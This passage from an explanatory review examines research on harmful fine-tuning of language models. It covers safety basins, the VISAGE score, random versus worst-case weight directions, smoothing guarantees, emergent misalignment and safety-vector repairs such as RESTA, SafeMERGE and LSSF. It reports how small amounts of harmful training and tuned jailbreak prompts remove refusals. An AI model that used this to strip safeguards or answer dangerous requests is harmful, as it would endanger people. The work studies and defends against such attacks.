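These rates are higher than the 50.0% harmfulness rate that Qi and colleagues measured for the same Llama 2 model after ten examples. Some of the gap probably comes from Qi's stricter scoring, since the phrase search also counts answers that are vague, useless or hedged with warnings. The test requests also differed. Peng and colleagues defend the phrase search by citing Qi's finding that it agrees closely with GPT-4's judgements, but that finding does not cover the damaged models at the edges of the landscape.

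To follow the fine-tuning run, they saved the weights after each of five passes through the hundred harmful examples. A random direction would have shown almost none of the movement, because fine-tuning travels in a few directions and a random one is nearly perpendicular to them. The usual remedy, principal component analysis, finds the directions in which the saved weights vary most, but it was too expensive with seven billion weights per checkpoint. They used the line from the first model to the last instead. In the notation of the interpolation formula, a checkpoint θₜ lands at

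λₜ = (θₜ − θ_safe) · (θ_harmful − θ_safe) / ‖θ_harmful − θ_safe‖²

where the dot multiplies matching weights and adds up the products. The chat model lands at 0 and the final model at 1 by construction. In between, the projection keeps the movement along the line and discards the rest. A checkpoint that has moved 3 units along the line and 4 units sideways is 5 units from the start, but the projection places it at 3. The attack success rate plotted at that spot belongs to a mixture of the two end models, and the checkpoint's own rate could be different.

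The final version of the plot shows the plane through three models: the chat model, the harmful one, and the one trained on harmful and safe examples together. The directions from the chat model to the other two may not be perpendicular, so Peng and colleagues subtracted from the second direction its overlap with the first, then rescaled the result to the same length. The harmful run moves quickly into the region of high attack success, while the mixed run ends where attack success is low.

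They concluded from this that harmful fine-tuning moves a model out of the safety basin and that safe examples help keep it inside. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, repeats this as a description of what the attack essentially does. The description is accurate but explains little, because a low attack success rate defines the basin, so any fine-tuned model that still refuses is inside it by definition. The mixed run could have stayed inside for the same reason as Qi's, because its training also minimised the loss on refusals.

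The basin's width in random directions is also a poor guide to how far harmful fine-tuning must move the weights, because a random direction almost never matches one of the few that undo refusals. *AsFT* found that the basin is much narrower along a harmful direction. The two kinds of plot also use different scales. A step of 0.1 in a random direction changes each layer's weights by a tenth of their norm, whereas a step of 0.1 on the line to the harmful model covers a tenth of the distance from the safety-tuned model to the harmful one.

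The plots also could not have revealed a barrier, because the harmful model answered all 80 requests and no mixture on the line could score higher. The loss on harmful answers, which the training run minimised, could have had a hump anywhere along the line without affecting the attack success rate. The steep wall of the basin does not show whether it did, so that loss would have to be measured directly.

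### The VISAGE score

Peng and colleagues turned the random-direction plots into a single number, VISAGE, short for "volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation". It is their measure of a basin's depth, the average margin below the worst possible attack success rate:

VISAGE = average of [S_max − S(α)], with α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5

S(α) is the attack success rate at α, and S_max is 100. If 70% of the perturbed models refuse everything and the other 30% answer 90% of the requests, the score is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73. Peng and colleagues average over three random directions because they found with Llama 2 that this gave a result close to the average over eight.

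The published formula has an extra condition, S < S_max. If this excludes models that answer every request from the average, the score reflects little of the basin's width. A basin with a floor at 0% and vertical walls up to 100% would then score 100 however narrow it was.

Peng and colleagues claim that a model with a higher VISAGE score is safer after fine-tuning, whatever the fine-tuning data. Their evidence is the table above. Llama 2 scored 85.32 and Vicuna 73.26, and Llama 2 had the lower attack success rate after every harmful run, but by only 4.0, 3.8 and 1.3 percentage points. On the 80-request set, the two models tied at 100% after a hundred examples. With just two models, a score unrelated to safety would still put them in the right order half the time. The three runs per model add little evidence because they compare the same two models.

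The share of requests each model answered before fine-tuning is a simpler predictor and would have done as well as VISAGE, since it gives the same order, with Vicuna at 2.5% and Llama 2 at 0.2%. The two models also share a pretrained parent, so the comparison provides no evidence about other model families. Llama 3 would be a better test case because VISAGE ranks it above Llama 2, even though Llama 3 answered two of the 520 requests before fine-tuning and Llama 2 answered one.

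Chance in the training run could also produce gaps of this size. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five copies of each model on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. The widest spread was in a one-billion-weight Llama model, whose copies had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. That study used a different model, dataset and benchmark, so its nine-point spread doesn't transfer directly, but a four-point difference still needs repeated runs before anyone can attribute it to the shape of the loss landscape.

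The score is also less precise than its two decimal places suggest. The same paper gives Vicuna-7B-v1.5 a score of 73.26 in its fine-tuning results and 77.37 with the default prompt in its comparison of system prompts. A new draw of random directions might explain the difference. Vicuna scores below Llama 2 either way, by 12 points with the first figure and 8 with the second.

System prompts matter far more. When Peng and colleagues removed the default prompt from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, its VISAGE score fell from 74.11 to 20.78 with the weights unchanged. Without its default prompt, the original Vicuna was at a local maximum of the attack success rate, so some slightly perturbed versions were safer than the released model. The shape of the safety landscape therefore depends on both the weights and the prompt. Anyone who downloads open weights also chooses the prompt, so a score computed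 with the developer's prompt can be far too favourable.

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Of six published jailbreak prompts aimed at Llama 2, four worked on the original weights, but small random changes to the weights could make them fail. Attackers had tuned these prompts to one exact model, so for these prompts the original weights were an unusually vulnerable point rather than the safe centre of a basin.

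*When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) proposes a more direct measure of fine-tuning risk: how soon a model fine-tuned on harmful data reaches a chosen rate of compliance with requests. The paper argues that enough harmful training eventually breaks any small open-weight model, so the time taken is more informative than the outcome. A separate control applies random changes no larger than the targeted ones, to distinguish a model that is fragile in general from one that fails only in particular directions. VISAGE does not distinguish these cases because it averages only over random directions.

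### Barrier height remains unmeasured

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published the height of a loss barrier between a safety-tuned language model and a harmful model fine-tuned from it. A laboratory that already has both models could mix their weights in 21 proportions, in steps of 0.05, and compute each mixture's loss on general text, refusals and harmful answers. This would take 63 evaluations and no further training.

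In the closest experiment, from *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on an invented language in which each prompt combines a task with text to apply it to. Whether a prompt is unsafe depends on the combination, just as "design a cycle" is harmless but "design a bomb" is dangerous. Safety tuning taught the models to answer unsafe prompts with a single "null" token, the equivalent of a refusal.

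They did this in three ways: by training on the desired answers, by direct preference optimization (which trains on pairs of better and worse answers), and by unlearning, which also pushes the model away from the unwanted answers. They then tested mixtures of models that had learned to refuse by different methods. Accuracy on safe prompts did not drop much along the lines between these models, and the success rate of jailbreaks fell gradually from the weaker method to the stronger one.

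Jain and colleagues inferred that the models lie in the same loss basin. This is plausible, but they measured accuracy, which can stay flat while the loss rises, because a model can assign a lower probability to the right answer and still give it. Each line also connected two models that refuse harmful requests, so the result applies to different ways of making a model safe, not to the path from a safe model to a harmful one.

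They also moved in a straight line from an instruction-tuned model, which carries out unsafe tasks, to the safety-tuned model trained from it, which refuses them. In a similar experiment with the pretrained Llama 2 and its chat version, the gap between the model's internal responses to safe and unsafe requests widened steadily along the line. This is consistent with a smooth transition, but the gap is not a measure of loss. The compliant model here also comes before safety tuning, whereas a harmfully fine-tuned model comes after it and need not return to its earlier weights.

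*Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (2024) uses a closer pair of models. It interpolates between Llama 3 and a fine-tuned version of it, and continues a fifth of the distance beyond each end. At each step it compares the mixture's internal directions for harmlessness with those of the original model, and their similarity changes smoothly. This makes a sudden loss barrier less likely, but the loss also depends on the other directions in the model's internal responses.

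Huang and colleagues recorded falling losses during harmful fine-tuning, but only along the path that training took. If the weights move as little as Rofin's approximation requires, there should also be almost no barrier on the straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights for a model fine-tuned on ten or a hundred examples.

### Around the harmful model

If harmful fine-tuning moves a model out of one loss basin, the model might end up in another. A wide, stable region around the harmful model would affect how hard it is to restore the model's refusals.

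*HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied Peng's random changes to a harmfully trained model and found a flat plateau of high attack success around it. The phrase search would tend to produce such a plateau regardless of the loss, because random damage can easily destroy a model's tendency to refuse but is very unlikely to create one. If the damage is severe enough to turn the answers into nonsense, the search counts those as successful attacks too. Evidence for a basin would have to come from measuring the loss on harmful answers around the harmful model.

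Experiments on emergent misalignment do measure a loss. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow field starts to behave badly in unrelated ones. In *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

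They also trained a narrow version by penalising departures from the original model's behaviour in other fields. This model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. They made three pairs of broad and narrow models, each pair using a different kind of small trainable addition to one layer, with the rest of the model frozen.

To compare stability, they mixed noise into the trained addition:

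x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y

Here x is the learned addition, y is random noise perpendicular to it, and ε sets the amount of noise. If y is as long as x, the noise turns the addition away from the direction that training found without changing its length. The loss on bad medical advice rose faster in the narrow models than in the broad ones, for all three kinds of addition and at every level of noise. The broad models also reached a lower loss with a smaller change to the original model.

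When Turner, Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty and kept training, the narrow models became broad. This suggests that no high barrier in the loss on bad medical advice separates the two solutions. Restoring the penalty eventually made a broad model narrow again, but that training minimised the sum of the loss and the penalty, not the loss alone. A reader of the post asked whether a tunnel of low loss connects the two solutions or a barrier divides them, and one of the team replied that plots might follow.

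In these experiments, the broad solution is flatter than the narrow one. However, the experiments do not compare either solution with the safety-tuned starting point, and they involve bad medical advice, which is a different failure from answering dangerous requests. The results make it plausible that a stable region exists around a harmful model, but they do not show how large the region is or whether a loss barrier surrounds it.

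Later work casts doubt on how stable misaligned models are in general. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) alternated between misaligning models and realigning them. At first a handful of good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but most of that effect came from a difference in answer length between the two datasets. With the lengths equalised, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. There may still have been a basin, since each switch of dataset also changed the loss that training minimised.

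## Random and chosen directions in Qwen, Llama and Mistral

Peng and colleagues plotted random directions and the line to a harmful model on different scales, so the widths along them are hard to compare. *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) puts both kinds of direction on one scale and adds a third, the direction that damages a model fastest. A revised version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 as *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. The models tested kept working after large random changes to the weights but failed after small changes in a chosen direction.

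### Three kinds of direction on one scale

Chen and colleagues tested the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model from October 2024. They moved each model's weights from θ to θ + α·δ and measured four abilities: general knowledge on MMLU, mathematics on GSM8K (school word problems), coding on HumanEval (short programs) and safety on AdvBench. Every direction δ has the same length, so a given α is the same distance from the original model in all three cases:

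- For a *random direction*, they draw bell-curve noise as Peng did, with a standard deviation of 1, but do not rescale it layer by layer. The value of α is then the standard deviation of the noise on each weight.
- For the *worst-case direction*, they search for the δ that raises the loss most at a fixed distance from θ. They improve δ by gradient steps and reset its length after each one.
- For a *fine-tuning direction*, they take the difference between a fine-tuned model and the original and stretch it to the common length.

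The vertical axis of the plots is labelled "loss", but it shows rescaled benchmark scores. For each ability, the team subtracted the lowest score, divided by the highest and flipped the result, so that every curve runs from 0 at its best to 1 at its worst. The curves therefore show where an ability fails, but not how many points the score dropped. They also don't show the loss on any text, so they can't reveal a loss barrier.

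Along random directions, all four abilities in all three models stayed nearly constant up to some amount of noise and then collapsed. Different random draws gave nearly identical curves, so Chen and colleagues call this the "most-case" landscape. General knowledge had the widest basin in every model. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was just as wide, while the coding basin was narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower than the general-knowledge basin.

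In Llama and Qwen, refusals fail at about the same noise level as the models' other abilities, so a model just outside the safety basin is too broken to be dangerous. At some noise levels, however, Mistral still answers exam questions but no longer refuses reliably.

Chen and colleagues interpret the nested basins as forming in stages, with pretraining creating the wide general basin and later fine-tuning creating narrower ones inside it for mathematics, coding and safety. They observed the nesting only in finished chat models and inferred the order in which the basins formed. They didn't test the pretrained versions, which can't hold a conversation and would fail the benchmarks. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) provides some direct evidence about pretraining. It plots the actual loss along random directions while models with 170 million weights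 are being trained, and finds that the loss rises extremely steeply around the model early in training. That fits the idea that pretraining produces the width, though the paper doesn't examine refusals.

Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, the basins for all four abilities widened with each increase in size. The largest model tolerated nearly twice as much noise per weight as the middle one. Since it also has over four times as many weights, it can move about four times as far in a random direction. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to fine-tuning and jailbreaks, but they derive this from a theoretical bound and did not fine-tune the three sizes to compare them.

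No basin was visible in the worst-case direction. All four abilities reached their worst score at the smallest step plotted, so the plots give only an upper limit on the basin's width in that direction. An attacker would not want to use this direction, because it destroys the model's knowledge along with its refusals.

### Benign, ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B

Fine-tuning directions fall between these extremes. Chen and colleagues compared three, all starting from the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. The *benign* direction leads to Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an official version of the same model for very long inputs, which they treat as trained on similar data. The *normal* direction comes from one pass through Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers that differs more from Qwen's original training data. The *adversarial* direction comes from ten training steps on AdvBench.

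The benign direction looked much like a random one, and the model lost its safety only outside the basin. Along the Alpaca direction, the basin was narrower and its walls steeper. Along the adversarial direction, all four abilities failed quickly, and the model answered only with phrases such as "Sure, here is" and nothing after them.

That last result differs from Qi's experiments, where harmfully fine-tuned models gave substantive answers to dangerous requests. The training data probably contributed to the difference. AdvBench pairs each request with only the opening of a compliant answer, so a model trained on it learns to write the opening and stop. The safety test also came from AdvBench, so the model may have been tested on requests it had trained on. The run shows that a few training steps can ruin a model, but it is a poor example of training that removes refusals while preserving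 other abilities.

The conference abstract states that adversarial fine-tuning moves along "nearly worst-case directions". The curves look alike in that both drop sharply, but this does not establish that the directions are close, because two equally steep directions can be perpendicular.

Chen and colleagues also measured how far each kind of training had moved the weights. The right-hand column below shows this distance divided by the square root of 7 billion, their round figure for the number of weights. The result is the trained model's α on the plots.

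| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|
| To the official long-input version | 152.06 | 0.0018 |
| Alpaca, larger step size | 100.87 | 0.0012 |
| Alpaca, smaller step size | 37.87 | 0.00045 |
| AdvBench | 26.91 | 0.00032 |
| From the pretrained model to the chat model | 25.98 | 0.00031 |

The team puts the radius of the safety basin at about 251, the length of random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. Every change in the table is shorter than that, which the team takes as support for the view that fine-tuning inside the basin preserves a model's abilities. But the adversarial run is also inside the basin, and it did the most damage even though its change was shorter than that of either Alpaca run. The benign change was more than five times as long as the adversarial one. Distance alone therefore does not predict whether a model will still refuse.

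The distances also show that the plots extend far beyond the trained models. The adversarial plot runs to α = 0.03, more than 90 times as far as the model in the table. Most of that curve describes models that nobody trained, made by scaling up the change from fine-tuning. The collapse along it is real, but its width on the plot is weak evidence of what happens during the ten fine-tuning steps.

*AsFT* found that the basin is narrow along harmful directions and much wider along the alignment direction, which points from a model without safety tuning to the safety-tuned one. A single radius therefore can't describe the basin's shape.

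### A cliff without a barrier

Peng and colleagues found that Llama 2's exam scores changed gradually under random noise, whereas Chen and colleagues saw such scores hold steady and then collapse. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scoring. Peng's tests of ability used likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to a given answer, which changes smoothly as the weights change. Chen's tests graded the text that the model wrote as pass or fail. A damaged model may still rate the correct option on a multiple-choice question slightly above the others long after it has stopped writing readable sentences.

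A simple case shows how smooth changes in probability can produce a cliff. Suppose that a model starts its reply with either a refusal or a compliant opening, and that the log-odds of refusing (the natural logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of complying) fall in a straight line on the way from the safe model to the harmful one:

z(λ) = 4 − 10λ

The loss on the refusal is ln(1 + e^(−z)), and the loss on the compliant opening is ln(1 + e^z). Under greedy decoding, the model always writes the more probable opening.

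| λ | Log-odds of refusing | Probability of refusing | Greedy reply | Loss on refusal | Loss on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98.2% | refusal | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 88.1% | refusal | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 50.0% | tie | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | −2 | 11.9% | compliance | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 1 | −6 | 0.2% | compliance | 6.00 | 0.002 |

The attack success rate for this request is 0% up to λ = 0.4 and 100% beyond it. The loss on the refusal rises smoothly from 0.02 to 6.0, while the loss on compliance falls at every step, so training that minimised the loss on compliance could follow this line all the way. The behaviour changes abruptly, but there is no loss barrier, because neither loss ever exceeds the linear interpolation between its endpoint values.

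A benchmark averages over many requests, so its curve is this steep only if most requests flip at nearly the same point. With the same slope, a request that starts at log-odds of 2 flips at λ = 0.2, and one that starts at 6 flips at 0.6. If requests were spread evenly between those two, the curve would change gradually from λ = 0.2 to 0.6. Sampling also makes the change more gradual, because a model that samples its opening would already comply 27% of the time at λ = 0.3.

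Chen and colleagues do not accept thresholding as a full explanation. They point to experiments in which removing some parts of a language model left its abilities largely intact, but removing more parts soon destroyed its ability to converse. They hypothesize that large networks have so many surplus weights that many equivalent solutions lie close together and form a broad region of good models.

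The results for different model sizes partly support the explanation that pass-or-fail scoring produces the flat floor and its sharp edge. Scoring can explain why the edge is sharp, but the small and large Qwen models are scored the same way, and the large one tolerates more noise. The distance to the edge depends on how quickly noise weakens the model's preference for the right answer, which is a property of the weights. Plotting the loss on refusals along the same random directions would show how much of the flat floor remains without the pass-or-fail threshold.

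### The guarantee from surviving noise

Chen and colleagues also use *randomized smoothing* to work out how much protection a wide basin provides against fine-tuning in any direction, including the worst. This is a technique for proving that small changes to a classifier's input can't change its decision, and they apply it to the weights instead.

Let S(θ) be the average score, between 0 and 1, of the models obtained by adding random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight of θ. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance D, then

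S(θ_fine-tuned) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(S(θ_safe)) − D/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The theorem needs no assumption about the network. It works because the noisy versions of two models overlap heavily when the models are close together compared with σ. Most of the noisy models that one average includes are then about as likely to appear in the other, so the averages can't differ much.

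For Qwen2.5-7B, the team used σ = 0.003 and a smoothed safety score of 0.9, a figure they obtained from a statistical test with a 1% error rate. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the guaranteed score falls to 50% when D/σ = 1.28, which gives

D = 1.28 × 0.003 ≈ 0.0038

The guarantee falls from 83% at a distance of 0.001 to 2% at 0.01. A higher starting score helps little. Even if the smoothed model scored 0.99999, the guarantee would fall to 50% at a distance of 0.013.

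Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion weights, so random noise with the same σ has a typical length of 0.003 × √7,600,000,000, or about 260. (The figure of 251 above uses 7 billion.) The model keeps an average score of 0.9 after random moves of this length, but this guarantees a score of at least 0.5 only for moves up to 0.0038 in the worst direction, which is about 68,000 times shorter.

The two figures are compatible because random noise spreads its length over billions of directions. Along any one direction chosen in advance, such as the line to a harmful model, noise of total length 260 typically moves the weights by only 0.003. A random test therefore barely explores the harmful direction, even when the total noise is large. The ratio between the two distances is √d/1.28, where d is the number of weights, so it grows with model size and does not depend on σ.

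The bound is a minimum, so a model may stay safe well beyond it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all the fine-tuning runs they measured ended outside the guaranteed region, and explain that ordinary fine-tuning does not follow the worst direction. They list the region's radius as 0.1, but under their own formula, with σ = 0.003 and a score of 0.9, the guarantee at that distance is practically zero. The adversarial run moved the weights about 7,000 times as far as the 50% distance.

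A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could in principle keep every run inside the guaranteed region. Chen and colleagues suggest that future models might be large enough to learn new tasks within a region this small. The limit would be severe for Qwen2.5-7B, since the shorter Alpaca run travelled about 10,000 times the limit of 0.0038. Someone who has downloaded the weights could ignore the limit.

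The guarantee also applies only to the noise-averaged model. Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can run it without noise, and it could then comply with every request even if most noisy copies of it refused. Chen and colleagues propose adding one random draw of noise and give a second theorem for that case, but its guarantee is reduced by a penalty that grows with the fastest rate at which the unsmoothed score can change. A pass-or-fail score can jump from 0 to 1 at a single point, so that rate has no upper limit and the theorem guarantees nothing.

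The same mathematics applies to changes to a prompt, because replacing a token has the same effect inside the model as changing the weights that represent it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the guarantee covers little more than swaps between special or rarely used tokens, and between versions of some words with and without a leading space. It therefore offers almost no protection from a jailbreak that rewrites the request.

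### Widening the basin with noisy training

If a wider basin strengthens the guarantee, developers could try to train one. Chen and colleagues propose the Gaussian-augmented optimizer, or GO optimizer, which changes one part of ordinary training. At each step it adds fresh random noise ε to the weights, computes the gradient for the noisy model, and applies the resulting update to the original weights. Over many steps this minimises the average loss of the noisy models:

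average over ε of −log p(x | θ + ε)

The training therefore favours weights whose neighbours also predict the text x well.

The team fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights for four passes through UltraFeedback, a dataset of varied conversations, using noise with σ = 0.005 or 0.01. The fine-tuned models could still hold a basic conversation under noise that made the original model incoherent. According to the abstract, basins can easily be made five times larger.

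Inside the wider basin, the noisy models performed only about as well as a model trained on UltraFeedback alone, with no pretraining. Across that region, the retrained model had kept a basic ability to converse but had lost most of the benefit of pretraining. Chen and colleagues suspect that the optimizer has to be used during pretraining, so that a model acquires its knowledge in a form that survives noise. They have not tested this because training a 7-billion-weight model takes more memory than one 80-gigabyte processor has, and the software for splitting training across several processors did not support their optimizer.

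Even a successful fivefold widening of the basin would raise the 50% guarantee only from 0.0038 to about 0.019. Covering the adversarial run would take a basin about 7,000 times as wide. The noise would need a standard deviation of about 21, which is far larger than the weights, and no model would still work with that much noise.

Noisy training might slow harmful fine-tuning by more than the theorem guarantees, since the bound is only a minimum. One reason to doubt this is that the optimizer averages over all directions, so a few steep ones among billions barely affect the loss it minimises, and harmful fine-tuning can follow those. Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune a widened model on harmful examples. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with noise and one without, give both the same safety tuning, and count the steps of harmful fine-tuning before each stops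 refusing.

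## Adding and subtracting safety vectors

Researchers can also move through weight space by taking the change that one training run made to the weights and adding it to a different model. This is called task arithmetic. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues studied it in 2022 and found that adding such a change strengthens the behaviour it came from, while subtracting it weakens that behaviour. The change is called a task vector:

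τ = θ_after − θ_before

The edited model is θ + γ·τ, where the coefficient γ sets how much of the change to add. This step needs no training, only one multiplication and one addition per weight. It works because, over short distances, adding a difference in weights has nearly the same effect as adding a difference in output scores. Rofin and colleagues gave the same explanation for their film-review models.

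A safety vector is a task vector for refusals:

δ_safe = θ_safe − θ_unsafe

Varying γ moves the model along a straight line in weight space. If refusals return along that line while the model keeps its other abilities, the loss on general text probably has no large barrier there. How much we can infer from this about the line between a safe and a harmful model depends on where the vector is added.

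### Which line the vector follows

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, used a safety vector to repair models that had lost refusals during harmless fine-tuning, a method they call RESTA. To get θ_unsafe, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. They did not use the pretrained model because its difference from the chat model also includes everything else that chat training taught.

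Their vector is therefore the straight line from a harmful model to the safe model it came from. Adding it to that same harmful model gives

θ_harmful + γ·δ_safe = (1−γ)·θ_harmful + γ·θ_safe

which is ordinary linear interpolation. At γ = 1 it returns the original safe model. RESTA adds the vector to a third model, one fine-tuned for a new skill. Bhardwaj and colleagues assume that this model's weights are the sum of three parts:

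θ_tuned = θ_safe + δ_task − λ·δ_safe

The term δ_task is the useful change and λ is the amount of safety lost. Adding γ·δ_safe changes the safety term to −(λ−γ)·δ_safe, so the safety loss cancels when γ = λ.

The repaired model then moves parallel to the line between the safe and harmful models, and it may cover only part of the distance. Suppose the safe model is at position 0 on that line and the harmful one at 1, and the fine-tuned model is level with 0.3 but off to one side. With γ = 0.5, it moves from 0.3 to −0.2, so its path runs alongside only the stretch from 0.3 to 0 and then continues past the safe model. Intact abilities along this path make a barrier between the safe and harmful models less plausible, but they are not a direct test.

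### Abilities at intermediate coefficients

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five datasets: general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, plus code and mathematics. They did this both by training all the weights and by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small adapters for some weight matrices. They used GPT-4 to judge the models' answers to 550 harmful questions.

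The original model gave harmful answers to 2.2% of the questions. Full fine-tuning raised this rate to an average of 22.2% across the five datasets, and adding half the safety vector lowered it to 4.7%. LoRA fine-tuning raised the average to 33.6%, and adding the vector lowered it only to 13.2%. The models mostly kept their new skills after the vector was added. The largest relative loss was in the LoRA model for code, whose score fell from 15.9% to 14.6%.

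The 100 questions used to make the vector came from the same set of 550, which makes these results look better than they otherwise would. But the LoRA average also fell on a separate benchmark, from 18.2% to 5.9%. Repair was less complete on Vietnamese translations of the 550 questions, where the original model scored 10.2%, the LoRA models 53.6% and the repaired ones 27.4%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also varied γ for the model fine-tuned on Chinese instructions. Task performance stayed close to its starting value up to γ = 1, while safety rose to the level of the original Llama 2. One would expect this kind of curve without a large barrier, although it shows accuracy on one task rather than loss on general text.

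A simpler repair doesn't require a harmful model. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) linearly interpolated between a safety-tuned model and its own fine-tuned version. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-It and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four skills, varying the fine-tuned model's share from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The trade-off between skill and attack success changed smoothly across these steps, and some mixtures were more skilled than both of the models they combined. On a set of reasoning problems, Llama 3 scored 61.3% before fine-tuning and 67.8% after, while the selected mixture scored 69.2%. The mixture's attack success rate on 330 harmful requests was 6.4%, compared with 1.2% for the original model and 12.4% for the fine-tuned one.

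Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, retested this merging on four models as a baseline for their own method, with a coefficient of 0.5. Their printed formula adds half of the safety-tuned model to all of the fine-tuned one, which would increase every weight by about half. The merged models kept their general abilities, so the mixture was probably even. If so, the results show how the score at the midpoint of the line between the two models compares with the average of the scores at its ends. The table gives results for the models fine-tuned on school mathematics.

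| Model | Maths accuracy: original, midpoint, fine-tuned | Average of ends | Harmful answers: original, midpoint, fine-tuned | Average of ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.7%, 25.9%, 27.4% | 25.0% | 5.0%, 9.5%, 27.8% | 16.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8%, 77.1%, 78.2% | 76.0% | 11.3%, 13.5%, 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 58.4%, 69.3%, 70.1% | 64.3% | 18.2%, 17.4%, 25.3% | 21.8% |
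| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.6%, 65.7%, 77.0% | 65.8% | 14.2%, 17.7%, 22.1% | 18.2% |

Accuracy at the midpoint was above the average in three cases and 0.1 points below it in the fourth. It was also above the average for all four models when the new skill was answering biomedical questions. Djuhera and colleagues treat the lost accuracy as a drawback of merging, which is fair if the goal is to keep the whole skill. But the results are also evidence that ability does not dip at the midpoint of the straight line between a safety-tuned model and a harmlessly fine-tuned descendant.

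The harm rate was below the average in every row, so going halfway back removed more than half of the added harm in all four models. Most of the safety was therefore lost in the second half of the line from the safety-tuned model to the harmfully fine-tuned one. This fits the threshold effect described earlier, in which the odds of refusing change steadily but a model's answer flips only when the odds cross 50-50.

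### Vectors that damage the model

RESTA did less well in later tests. Djuhera and colleagues could not obtain the original harmful data, so they built new safety vectors from other datasets. Qwen-2.5's accuracy in mathematics had risen from 54.6% to 77.0%, but adding the vector lowered it to 56.3%, erasing nearly all of that gain. Harmful answers fell only from 22.1% to 18.3%. General knowledge, measured on MMLU, slipped from 68.5% to 67.7%, so the vector had not broken the model as a whole.

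*LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports worse damage from RESTA. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned to sort questions by topic, did so with 63% accuracy and refused 4% of harmful requests from AdvBench. RESTA raised refusals to 33% but cut accuracy to 25%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same task, RESTA raised refusals from 20% to 94% and cut accuracy only from 68% to 63%.

The Llama result shows that moving in a straight line along a safety vector can produce a bad model. It does not show a loss barrier, because that requires higher loss between two trained models, and the model at the end of this move was not trained. That model may be bad only because the vector was too long or pointed partly in the wrong direction.

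Two newer methods try to add less of the vector, or to add it in fewer places. SafeMERGE works layer by layer. It starts from the difference between a model's chat and pretrained versions and uses it to define a set of directions for each layer. It then computes the cosine similarity between the layer's fine-tuning change and the projection of that change onto those directions. If the similarity is below a threshold, usually around 0.7, SafeMERGE mixes the layer's change with the corresponding change from a separate safety adapter:

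ΔW_merged = α·ΔW_tuned + (1−α)·ΔW_safety

The safety adapter comes from training the same starting model on harmful prompts with safe answers. In the mathematics experiments, α was 0.7 or 0.8, so most of the change from fine-tuning remained.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this repair reduced harmful answers from 28.3% to 8.8%, below the original model's 11.3%. Mathematics accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 78.2% before. On Qwen-2.5, harmful answers fell from 22.1% to 10.1% and accuracy rose from 77.0% to 78.4%. Merging as few as eight layers removed much of the harm. Raising the threshold merged more layers, which improved safety further but somewhat weakened the new skill.

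The choice of layers mattered greatly. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers by how far their weights had moved instead of by direction, Llama 3.1's mathematics accuracy fell to 42.1%, far below both the original and the fine-tuned model. Mixing only some layers of two good models can therefore produce a bad one, even if performance changes smoothly along the straight line between them.

LSSF keeps the whole model in play but removes parts of the safety vector. Zhou and colleagues run 128 harmful queries with refusals through the safe model and record the outputs of each layer. Singular value decomposition then finds the directions in which those outputs vary most. Projecting the safety vector onto the leading directions gives a smaller correction:

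θ_repaired = θ_tuned + α·P·δ_safe

where P is the projection, computed separately for each layer. The number of directions kept also varies by layer, according to how widely the variation is spread across them.

With LSSF, Llama 3.1 scored 64% on the topic-sorting task where RESTA had damaged it, and it refused every AdvBench prompt. Qwen2.5 kept its 68% accuracy and also refused every prompt. A model that refuses every harmful prompt may also refuse harmless questions, and accuracy at sorting text is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Still, the comparison suggests that RESTA's damage came from parts of the vector that were not needed for refusals.

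### Past the safety-tuned model

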